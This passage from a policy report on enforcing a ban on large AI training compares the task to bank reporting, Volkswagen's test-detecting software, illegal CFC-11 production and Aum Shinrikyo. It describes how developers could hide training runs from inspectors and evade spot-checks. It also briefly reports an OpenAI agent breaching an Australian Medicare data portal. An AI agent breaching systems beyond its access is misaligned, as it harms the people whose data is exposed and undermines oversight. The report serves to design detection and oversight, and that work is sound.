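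**Banks will report too much.** Regulators fine banks for missing suspicious activity, so a cautious bank may report anything doubtful and leave investigators to sort it out. American regulators proposed in 2026 to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, which should reduce unnecessary reports but could also make some banks less careful. A precise request would help more. Banks could act on a warning about new companies that buy more than a certain value of servers, but if regulators asked for anything suspicious about AI, banks would report thousands of ordinary purchases.

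**Rich owners use lawful money.** This is the hardest objection to answer. Banks largely monitor for money from crime, and a billionaire can pay for chips with money from a legal business. A transfer from a family investment firm to a technology company would not normally stand out. Banks must also by law consider what a payment is for, but they need some reason to doubt the customer's explanation, and few will want to offend a very profitable client. Wealth managers do not always meet their existing duties. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS's American brokerage $125 million for deliberate violations, its second penalty against the firm. Investigators would do better to rely on suppliers and employees when the buyer is a billionaire.

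**Criminals can pay in cryptocurrency.** A criminal group may already hold its wealth in cryptocurrency, and some chip dealers might accept it. But most landlords and electricity companies want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money must, like banks, check their customers and report suspicions. Public transaction records also help investigators, and American authorities have seized a large amount of bitcoin that they link to Prince Group, an alleged criminal conglomerate based in Cambodia.

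FinCEN's policy is mixed. Willkie (2026), a law firm bulletin, reports that in May 2026 FinCEN warned banks about Iranian procurement networks that use front companies and digital assets. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that in November FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers and to cover cryptocurrency.

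**Some states will not cooperate.** A bank in such a state may file no report, or its government may ignore one. Other countries can still see some of the payments. In its Russia study, FinCEN found that payments between foreign companies often passed through accounts at American banks. The United States can also cut off a foreign payment network. In October 2026, FinCEN proposed to bar transfers connected with agents of A7, a Russia-linked payment network, according to Newsroom America. Such a measure could disrupt a developer buying chips abroad, but it would have little effect on one that paid a local dealer in local currency for chips already in the country.

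### Why banks need a defined offence

Private training is legal today, so even a bank that discovered a secret project would usually have no crime to report. A ban on large training runs would make them a crime, but banks could not observe it, because it would take place inside a data centre, perhaps months after the last payment.

A ban would be easier for banks to enforce if it also regulated purchases. A state could, for example, require anyone buying more than 100 AI chips to register first, naming the real owner and the site where the chips will run. Buying without a registration number or giving a false name would then be an offence in itself, and a bank could check for either in minutes without knowing anything about AI.

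The law would also have to require banks to report such breaches. According to Fazzi's *Export Controls, Sanctions, and Financial Intelligence*, British banks must report suspected breaches of trade sanctions, but Swiss banks have no equivalent duty. Neither country's export-control law requires banks to report suspected violations, so reports have to come through the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. Fazzi considers this inefficient. Those rules would work especially badly for secret training, since a developer can break the ban with legally obtained money and earn nothing from the crime.

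International standards have a similar gap. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the financial crime rules that most countries follow and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. Its standards cover "proliferation financing", and in June 2025 it published its first report on complex proliferation financing schemes. Fazzi argues that every member of the United Nations is already legally required to make its banks report suspicious activity. A separate network, the Egmont Group, connected 166 national units like FinCEN as of 2023, according to Egan and Heim.

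The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) defines proliferation financing as providing money or other resources for the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including their means of delivery and related materials. Buying chips to train a general-purpose model would not count unless the buyer had such a weapon in mind. States that adopted a ban would have to widen the definition or agree on a new standard. Otherwise, a bank in one country might have to report a purchase that a bank in another treated as ordinary trade, and a secret developer could open its account in the second country.

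## Volkswagen's emissions software: a company that deceived its regulators

An established AI company can buy chips without arousing suspicion, and could run a banned project in the same building and with the same staff as its lawful work. The German carmaker Volkswagen (VW) similarly hid illegal conduct inside a lawful business. From 2009 to 2015 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that made them pass official pollution tests but let them pollute far more on the road. Regulators knew the company well and approved its cars every year. The fraud began to come to light only when a university team measured emissions from three cars on ordinary roads.

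### How the cars passed

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog, were about to take full effect. Their supervisors concluded that they could not design a car that met the limits and attracted enough customers. The engineers instead wrote software to recognise the official test, in which a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but the software weakened them on the road, where NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted all this in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, under which it pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017.

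Cheating also made the cars easier to sell. In larger models, VW's subsidiary Audi reduced the dose of a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. The cars could then have a smaller tank for the solution and a bigger boot, and drive further between services.

VW sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States. German prosecutors put the number of vehicles involved at more than nine million, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, a November 2026 report on the last of the large trials.

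### The road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned the tests. It was looking for evidence to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions, not for fraud, and expected cars built for the American market to provide that evidence, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University research centre that did the work. The centre received about $69,000 for the project, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recalled in a conference talk.

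In spring 2013 the researchers rented two cars and got a third from a private owner. They fitted each with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust, and drove five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car about 4,000 km on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle. California's official laboratory tested two of the cars on rollers for comparison. The table gives the results from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

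| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (2.0-litre engine) | 15–35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, half the limit |
| B (2.0-litre engine) | 5–20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit |
| C (3.0-litre engine) | within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | no result given |

The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 g/km. Car A therefore emitted between 0.65 and 1.5 g/km on the road, roughly 30 to 70 times as much as in the laboratory. Engines usually emit more NOx when they start cold, and the road tests began with warm engines, so Car A should have emitted less on the road. Faulty instruments were unlikely to explain the difference, because the team had checked them against the laboratory's and Car C mostly stayed within the limit.

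The results still did not prove that anyone had cheated. European researchers had already found diesel cars exceeding their limits on the road by an average of four to seven times, and some emission controls work badly at low speeds for ordinary technical reasons. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars and did not name the manufacturers. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two worst cars were Volkswagens.

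American rules did not require road tests for passenger cars. Officials could check used cars, but they used the same rollers and the same published sequences. Testing more cars would therefore only have produced more false passes. The university team succeeded because it chose its own cars and drove them in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

### Seventeen months of false answers

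VW employees learned of the results in March 2014. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's pollution regulator, worked with the federal EPA to find the cause. It ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. VW formed a task force, and senior staff decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 its employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical problems. In December the company announced a voluntary recall, still without revealing the software.

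The regulators' greatest power over VW was that they could refuse to approve the next year's cars. When they threatened to do so, VW's supervisors approved a script that would have continued the deception at a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015. One employee ignored the instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently in tests. VW formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, more than two years after the road tests, and the EPA made it public on 18 September.

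Even suspicious regulators could be fooled. In early 2015 CARB refused to approve Audi's 3.0-litre cars until the company confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's staff gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB took their word for it and approved the cars the next day. Audi did not admit until November that those cars also contained illegal software.

### Who knew, and why they stayed silent

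Many people inside VW knew, and several objected. In May 2006 an engineer emailed colleagues to warn that the software, which came from Audi, was purely a way to cheat on emissions tests and that they could not use it as it was. That autumn, junior engineers took their objections to the head of engine development for the VW brand. He told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

More people learned of the software in 2012, when parts of some customers' exhaust systems failed. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the equipment. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then changed the software to recognise tests more reliably. VW installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told the customers that it was an improvement.

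The admitted facts do not explain why each person stayed silent, but their position was difficult. They had complained to the managers who had approved the cheating, so going further meant going over those managers' heads or outside the company. Waiting also made disclosure more expensive. By April 2014, when the task force was calculating the fine per car if regulators discovered the truth, there were already hundreds of thousands of cars.

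Employees elsewhere have faced similar choices. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing them, often more than the investors, auditors and financial regulators whose job it seemed to be. People were more likely to come forward if they had good access to information or could earn a reward. Concern for reputation mattered little, except to journalists on big cases. Employees have the best information, but those who speak out often lose their jobs.

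### Fines without final verdicts

In January 2017 VW agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and American prosecutors charged six executives and employees, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company had already promised about $11 billion to compensate customers and reduce pollution. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*, its American penalties and compensation eventually passed $20 billion, which works out to more than $34,000 for every affected car in the country.

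Courts have taken much longer to deal with the people responsible. Audi's former chief executive, Rupert Stadler, received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine in 2023. In May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former VW managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and another engineer, Hanno Jelden, received two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences. The verdicts are under appeal.

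Martin Winterkorn, VW's chief executive at the time, denies criminal responsibility. The court has provisionally halted his trial because he is not fit to attend. A trial of six more former managers and employees opened on 24 November 2026, with hearings scheduled until December 2028, 22 years after the engineers first objected. Prosecutors have 34 cases open over suspected false testimony in the earlier proceedings, so some witnesses may have kept protecting the company or themselves long after the scandal broke.

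A secret AI developer could expect a similar delay between discovery and punishment. Large fines may deter a company with a lot to lose, but an individual manager might reasonably doubt that discovery would soon lead to prison.

### How much corporate fraud comes to light

A famous scandal cannot show how many others stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. When Andersen went out of business in 2002 after a scandal over its client Enron, its other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with regulators, investors and journalists, examined these companies unusually closely.

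This extra scrutiny revealed about three times as much fraud as at other companies, Dyck explained in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If both groups had been equally dishonest to begin with, then:

normal detection rate = detection rate under heavy scrutiny ÷ 3

Scrutiny can find at most 100% of frauds, so the normal detection rate is at most one-third. If the scrutiny found only 75%, the normal rate would be 25%, which is also the median Epoch AI chose for chip smuggling. This method's weak point is its assumption that the two groups were equally dishonest. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than average, that explains part of the difference, and the normal detection rate is higher than this method suggests.

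Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Misleading investors and breaking a training ban are different offences with different rewards and penalties, so the estimate does not imply that a tenth of AI companies would break a ban. The detection rate is more useful, though it may overstate how often secret training would be detected, because such training leaves no cheated investors with a reason to sue.

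### The chance that somebody talks

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a secret can last in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). If the number of insiders stays constant, his formula for the chance of exposure is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of insiders, t is the number of years, and p is the chance that any one insider exposes the secret in a given year. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them does so in a year. Grimes estimated p from three scandals. His lowest value, from the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, was about 4 in a million. His highest, from a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, was about 245 in a million.

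Thirty insiders would be a team about the size of Arcee. Three thousand would be most of the staff of a large AI company.

| Insiders | Years | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.2% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 11% | 99.5% |

Having a hundred times as many insiders makes exposure much more likely, but the choice of p matters almost as much, and the evidence for it is weak. The three scandals used to estimate p all became public, and leaving out secrets that were kept makes the estimate too high. But Grimes also counted about 30,000 people for the surveillance programme, roughly the whole staff of the agency that ran it. Far fewer probably knew the details, which would make p too low.

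Grimes's formula also has mathematical problems. It never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, no matter how many insiders there are. A simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), has no such ceiling and gives 52% instead of 41% for 3,000 insiders at the highest p. In Grimes's version for groups that shrink as members die, the total chance of exposure can fall over time, which is impossible.

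Volkswagen illustrates another weakness of the formula, which treats each insider as equally likely to talk every year, independently of the others. At VW, engineers objected internally for years without telling regulators about the software, and the employee who finally did was already facing precise questions based on outside measurements. Regulators who know what to ask can make a confession much more likely. The numbers in the table are best read as a warning that a team of 30 could keep a secret for years if nobody outside suspected anything.

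### A hidden run among declared work

An AI company that broke a training ban could tell regulators about its data centres, chips and ordinary projects but leave out the banned training run. Inspectors who relied on the company's own records would be in much the same position as CARB before the road tests.

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it. If the model performed far better than its declared training compute could explain, regulators would have a reason to ask questions, as CARB did. But there might be an innocent explanation, such as better methods or distillation, and a company could avoid outside tests by keeping the banned model for internal use. Volkswagen had to sell its cars to the public, so anyone could rent one and measure its emissions on the road. It also needed a new certificate every year, which regulators could withhold. A developer that sold nothing would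 need no such approval, unless the ban required a licence to operate the data centre.

Electricity use would rarely show whether a company was hiding a training run. If a company had 100,000 H100-equivalents, a month-long run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy only about 1% of them. Inspectors could compare all the chip-hours with the declared jobs, but they could easily miss a 1% gap. Legitimate jobs can also be very inefficient, as Arcee's was, so inspectors could not easily tell how many chips a job should need.

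The nearest equivalent to a road test would be a surprise check of the chips themselves. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they hold. Inspectors could later ask the developer to show which declared training run had produced it. If a hidden run uses a share f of the chips, the chance that at least one of n random checks lands on it is:

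1 − (1 − f)^n

The table shows how many checks inspectors would need over 30 days for a 95% chance.

| Company's H100-equivalents | Hidden run | Share of chips | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 29 |
| 100,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even 3,000 automatic checks a month would be feasible if the chips supported them. But the calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips and times at random and recognise a banned job when they find one. If the company knew the schedule, it could pause the hidden run during checks, much as VW's software changed how its cars ran during emissions tests. The checks would also miss any chips left out of the declared inventory.

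Recognising a training run is harder than measuring a car's exhaust. NOx is a physical substance with a limit in grams, while an AI company may run thousands of lawful experiments, and inspectors would have to decide which of them belonged to the same training run. Companies would also resist letting outsiders copy their most valuable models, a problem that exhaust tests don't raise because exhaust contains no trade secrets.

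Employees might notice deception that inspectors miss. VW's engineers uncovered the cheating again in 2012 while investigating broken parts, and an AI engineer investigating why an approved job was short of chips might find a hidden job in the same way. Whether that engineer told anyone outside the company would depend partly on rewards for informants and on whether auditors worked inside it.

Regulators would also need to distinguish hiding something from reporting it late. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. The delay was serious, but it does not prove that OpenAI tried to conceal the breach. In Volkswagen's case, investigators had the script for the August meeting, the orders to destroy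 a document and many of the files that employees had deleted. They would need similar internal evidence to prove concealment by an AI company, and a legal duty to preserve training records would give them a better chance of finding it.

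## Banned CFC-11 production in eastern China

Many small manufacturers in eastern China broke a worldwide ban on CFC-11, an industrial chemical that damages the ozone layer. Volkswagen, by contrast, was a single large company that regulators already knew. The Chinese government had promised to enforce the ban, but local officials often did not. Foreign scientists discovered the violation by measuring the gas in the air after it drifted across borders.

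### The chemical and the ban

CFC-11 is a blowing agent for polyurethane foam. It evaporates as the other ingredients react and forms the bubbles that make the foam a good insulator for buildings and refrigerators. Some of the gas escapes during manufacture and the rest leaks out over decades. In the stratosphere, sunlight breaks it apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has ratified, required rich countries to stop producing CFC-11 and similar chemicals by the mid-1990s and developing countries to stop by 2010. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes China as the largest producer of ozone-depleting substances. China received money to replace them from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance, and reported that it had met the 2010 deadline.

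### An unexplained rise in emissions

In 2014 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), noticed odd variations in his air samples. He wondered at first whether he had made a mistake in the laboratory, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*. But all three of NOAA's measurement systems showed the same change.

Scientists can work out global emissions from the balance between what enters the air and what leaves it:

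emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

Natural processes destroy about 1.7% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, so without emissions its concentration would fall at that rate. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what was destroyed. Old foam could explain most of those emissions. By 2015–2017 the fall had slowed to 0.4% a year, and emissions were replacing about three-quarters of what was destroyed.

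Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions in 2014–2016 were 67,000 tonnes a year, 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes more than the 2002–2012 average. The margin is one standard deviation, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true increase lies outside it. Countries were reporting almost no CFC-11 production at the time.

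Two other measurements pointed to a source in the northern hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the two hemispheres grew by 50%. Starting in 2013, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also rose and fell with those of other industrial gases in autumn, when winds bring air from eastern Asia.

Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere could have accounted for at most half of the apparent increase. Montzka and colleagues also considered leaks from old buildings, but these would have to have increased improbably fast, and the increase should have appeared first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. New, unreported production was the most likely explanation, but measurements from Hawaii could not identify the country or the factories responsible.

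### From eastern Asia to two provinces

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blew from a polluting region, the CFC-11 concentration at a station rose above its normal level. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes would travel, as they explained in Dialogue Earth, and compared the simulations with their measurements to find where the gas was coming from.

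Eastern China emitted an estimated 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus about 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The eastern Chinese increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise in emissions.

The rest had no known source. Rigby and colleagues found no evidence of a large increase in the other places their stations could observe, but much of the world was outside the stations' range. Ray Weiss, one of the researchers, contrasted this patchy coverage with the 80 observation stations and some 300 seismographs used to detect secret nuclear tests. The method also locates where the gas escapes, which may be far from the plant that made it.

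By 2019 the extra emissions had largely disappeared. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to about the level of 2008–2012. A companion study, based on the Korean and Japanese stations, found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. The drop there accounted for 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the global fall, so other regions had probably cut their emissions too.

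None of these studies could determine how much CFC-11 the factories had made, because most of it may still be inside foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year for 2013–2018, depending on how much gas escapes during foam manufacturing.

### Why manufacturers used it

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that specialises in undercover work, began contacting Chinese foam companies soon after the first scientific paper. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11. The companies described this as common practice, and traders told EIA that most of the industry used it because it was cheaper and made better foam.

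EIA spoke to 22 companies, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. The companies were not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of the industry was cheating. But laboratory tests that EIA later commissioned confirmed that foam from some of them contained CFC-11.

Government policy had made cheating more attractive. China was promoting better-insulated buildings, which increased demand for foam, while reducing the supply of HCFC-141b, the main legal blowing agent. The price of HCFC-141b rose, and many small manufacturers did not know of newer alternatives or could not afford the equipment to use them.

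The risk of punishment was low. "The government doesn't check," a chemical salesman said in The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* (June 2018). A refrigeration expert told officials that many illegal producers had no business registration and some moved regularly. The town of Xingfu in Shandong alone had around 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment.

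Accounts differ on whether the manufacturers knew they were breaking the law. UPI (2018) reported that those who spoke to EIA said they knew. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory in Xingfu, told The New York Times that nobody had warned him about CFC-11 until 2017. Four officials arrived during the interview and ordered his factory to close.

### China's inspections and prosecutions

China at first rejected EIA's findings. At a treaty meeting in Vienna in July 2018, its delegation said that the report rested on unreliable sources and contained "baseless accusations", according to Yang. In a letter to the Guardian, the Chinese embassy in London said that investigators had visited 19 foam companies, found no CFCs at 12, detected CFC-11 at one and were still investigating the other six, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*.

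But the environment ministry was already acting. *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the Chinese government wrote and the UN Environment Programme circulated, describes three illegal plants that the authorities destroyed. One, in Liaoning province, was behind a seafood-processing workshop. The other two, in Henan, were in unused buildings owned by legitimate companies.

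Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 at ten. After laboratory tests, the ministry fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 each. In a second campaign in 2019, inspectors visited 656 companies, and samples from 37 needed further testing. Cooling Post reported that one of that year's unannounced inspections led to a prison sentence in a case against a company called Minghe, which had illegally bought and used 849.5 tons of CFC-11.

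The table compares what the authorities found with the scientists' estimates. The figure for seizures comes from China Daily, a state newspaper.

| | CFC-11, in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Unreported production worldwide, 2013–2018 | 25,000–100,000 a year |
| Extra emissions from eastern China, 2014–2017 | about 7,000 a year |
| Bought and used by Minghe | about 850 |
| Seized in all 14 known CFC-11 cases, 2010 to mid-2018 | 84 |
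| Found at the three plants destroyed in 2018 and 2019 | about 43 |

A seizure includes only the stock on hand that day, so the last two rows understate what the plants had produced. Even so, Minghe alone used ten times as much CFC-11 as the authorities had seized in more than eight years, and somebody must have supplied it. Clare Perry of EIA told Cooling Post that the three plants were too small to explain the amount of illegal production. The authorities evidently stopped much of the trade without publicly identifying most of the producers.

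### What officials knew

Officials in Shandong knew about the illegal production well before the scientists published. The New York Times found that a provincial environment office had described it as "quite vigorous" in 2016. A year later Shao Changying, a provincial environment official, wrote that the foam industry still used a large volume of illegal CFC-11 and that few offenders received the punishment they deserved. The province did close 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical between 2013 and 2015.

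Some local officials may have been complicit rather than negligent. Avipsa Mahapatra of EIA told Scientific American that businesses had boasted of getting calls from their municipality before inspections. This evidence is second-hand, and the businesses might have exaggerated their connections to impress a customer.

The national government must have known something about the illegal production, since the 14 cases in the official count began long before the scandal. In January 2018 it also tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. But no public document shows that it knew the scale of the production or decided to let it continue.

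The national government was therefore mainly negligent, although incapacity was part of the problem. China told the treaty's other parties in November 2018 that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". By September 2019 the ministry had given provinces just 30 portable detectors, and it did not plan to start building its own atmospheric monitoring stations until 2021. But China had joined the treaty in 1991 and had the money and expertise to build a better monitoring system sooner.

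### How much public exposure achieved

After the production was exposed, governments whose goodwill China valued put pressure on it. At the Vienna meeting, Samoa's delegate said that violations by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states. Japan's delegate said it might be hard to maintain support for the Multilateral Fund if countries that received its money were still producing CFC-11. Within four months, China went from denouncing EIA's report to describing its own weaknesses and inviting other countries to a seminar on enforcement.

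The timing suggests that exposure was not the only cause of the improvement. Zhang's account and the January 2018 controls show that a crackdown had begun before the first paper appeared in May. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China also fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already declining in 2017 or 2018. Exposure probably turned a patchy local effort into a national campaign.

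Some of the changes lasted. The ministry required plants that make carbon tetrachloride as a by-product to install continuous monitoring, and in 2026 it again tightened its rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, according to ChemRadar's *China Introduces New Regulations* (2026). But Yang reports that in 2023 and 2024 rising levels of two other controlled gases renewed suspicion of China.

### Whether AI training leaves a comparable signal

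AI training releases no distinctive substance into the air. Investigators can detect a data centre's heat and electricity use only at the site, as with xAI's data centre in Memphis. These measurements do not provide a global total that a scientist in another country could check against official reports.

The nearest equivalent to NOAA's calculation would be a count of chips:

missing chips = chips made − chips retired − chips at declared sites

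This count would be far too imprecise to expose a single developer. Even a 1% error in Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000 chips, and a developer would need only about 1,000 to reach the draft agreement's limit in a month. Manufacturers and owners could also falsify their records, while the Chinese factories had no way to alter air samples taken in Hawaii.

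Atmospheric monitoring would not have detected a single small offender either. The largest illegal plant that The New York Times described made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in 11 months. If all of it had escaped at once, global emissions would have risen by about 2%, less than the margin of error. Scientists noticed the violation because many factories broke the ban for years and the gas stays in the air for decades. They published their findings about five years after emissions began to rise, while a secret training run might last a month.

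People in other countries could discover a secret model if its owner used it, for example in cyberattacks that no known model could carry out. But the training would be over by then, and investigators would still have to work out whose model it was.

China's control of raw materials is a more useful precedent. Only 16 companies in the country produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, so from June 2019 the ministry could keep inspectors at all of them every day, which would have been impossible at thousands of foam factories. Advanced AI chips also come from a handful of manufacturers, and inspectors could watch these companies more easily than every building that might hold a cluster. But foam makers use up their CFC-11 and have to buy more, while a developer can use the same chips for years, and millions have already been sold.

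Other governments would also find it harder to pressure a host state without a signal like CFC-11. In Vienna, China's delegation praised the scientific paper and attacked EIA's interviews, even though both pointed to the same problem. Evidence of a secret training run would mostly resemble the interviews: an informant's account, a bank report or a supplier's suspicion. A government that wanted to protect the developer could dismiss all of these as unreliable, and foreign scientists would have no measurements of their own to answer it with.

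## Aum Shinrikyo's secret weapons programme

In the early 1990s, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo spent about five years trying to make biological and chemical weapons in Japan, a country with capable police, little violent crime and no wish to shelter anyone making weapons of mass destruction. Its members killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Aum was rich and closed to outsiders, and its leader cared more about his beliefs than about profit. Although few secret AI developers would want to kill anyone, Aum's history shows what such a group can and cannot do in a well-policed country.

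The fullest account of the weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study published by the Center for a New American Security. It draws on 25 interviews with current and former members. Twenty of the interviews were with Tomomasa Nakagawa, the leader's doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, who were both on death row. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk, so the account of his work relies mostly on his colleagues' memories.

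### Beliefs and crimes

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. He soon began predicting the end of the world. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how he first taught that his followers could prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Followers who joined full-time gave Aum everything they owned and cut ties with their families. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan.

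Aum's violence began with the cover-up of an accidental death. In 1988 a follower drowned during a religious exercise, and the leaders burned the body because the news could have hurt the group's application for legal recognition. When a witness to the death decided to leave, Asahara had him killed. In November 1989 six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, together with his wife and baby son. Asahara taught that an enlightened person could save a soul by killing someone who was accumulating bad karma.

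In 1990 Aum spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election, in which Asahara won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes in his district. He concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving and told his closest followers to obtain a biological weapon.

Fear of punishment did not make the leaders reconsider, and it may even have kept them together. A few days after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara called in the killers and had an aide read them the criminal law, under which they could be executed. None of them could go to the police without risking his life. A state that wants people inside a secret AI project to come forward would therefore need to offer leniency as well as rewards, especially if it set long prison terms for everyone involved.

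### What a billion dollars bought

The Japanese government estimated Aum's assets at more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a report by staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The money came from followers' property, expensive religious training and ordinary businesses such as noodle restaurants. One town paid Aum $9.2 million to leave. At the H100 prices used earlier, $1 billion would buy three times the chips needed to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, although Aum held some of its wealth in land and buildings.

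Aum bought land near Mount Fuji and set up front companies to order chemicals and equipment. It built a chemical factory where about 100 followers worked. The United Nations later valued the factory and its contents at $30 million. Aum's computer business paid about $300 million to a Taiwanese supplier over three years, according to Japanese press reports that cited the police. A similar group today could order AI hardware through such a business without its bank finding the payments unusual.

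Aum also attracted scientists. Hideo Murai, who oversaw much of the weapons work, had studied physics and had worked as a researcher at Kobe Steel. Endo had researched viruses at Kyoto University, and Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. The Senate staff repeated a report that Tsuchiya joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. Tsuchiya himself told Danzig and colleagues that he joined because, on his first visit, he felt himself leave his body while looking at a photograph of Asahara. His own account is the better evidence, and it suggests that a higher salary elsewhere would not have kept him out of Aum.

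### From failed sprayings to the subway attack

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–July 1990 | Members spray what they believe is botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, 20 to 40 times; nobody notices |
| October 1990 | Police arrest three leaders over a land purchase; Aum dismantles its weapons facilities |
| Summer 1993 | Members release anthrax bacteria in Tokyo without effect; Tsuchiya makes a small amount of sarin |
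| November–December 1993 | Two attempts to kill the leader of a rival religious group with sarin fail |
| 27 June 1994 | Sarin attack in Matsumoto, aimed at judges hearing a case against Aum |
| December 1994 | Members kill a man they suspect of informing the police, using the nerve agent VX |
| 20 March 1995 | Sarin attack on five trains in Tokyo |

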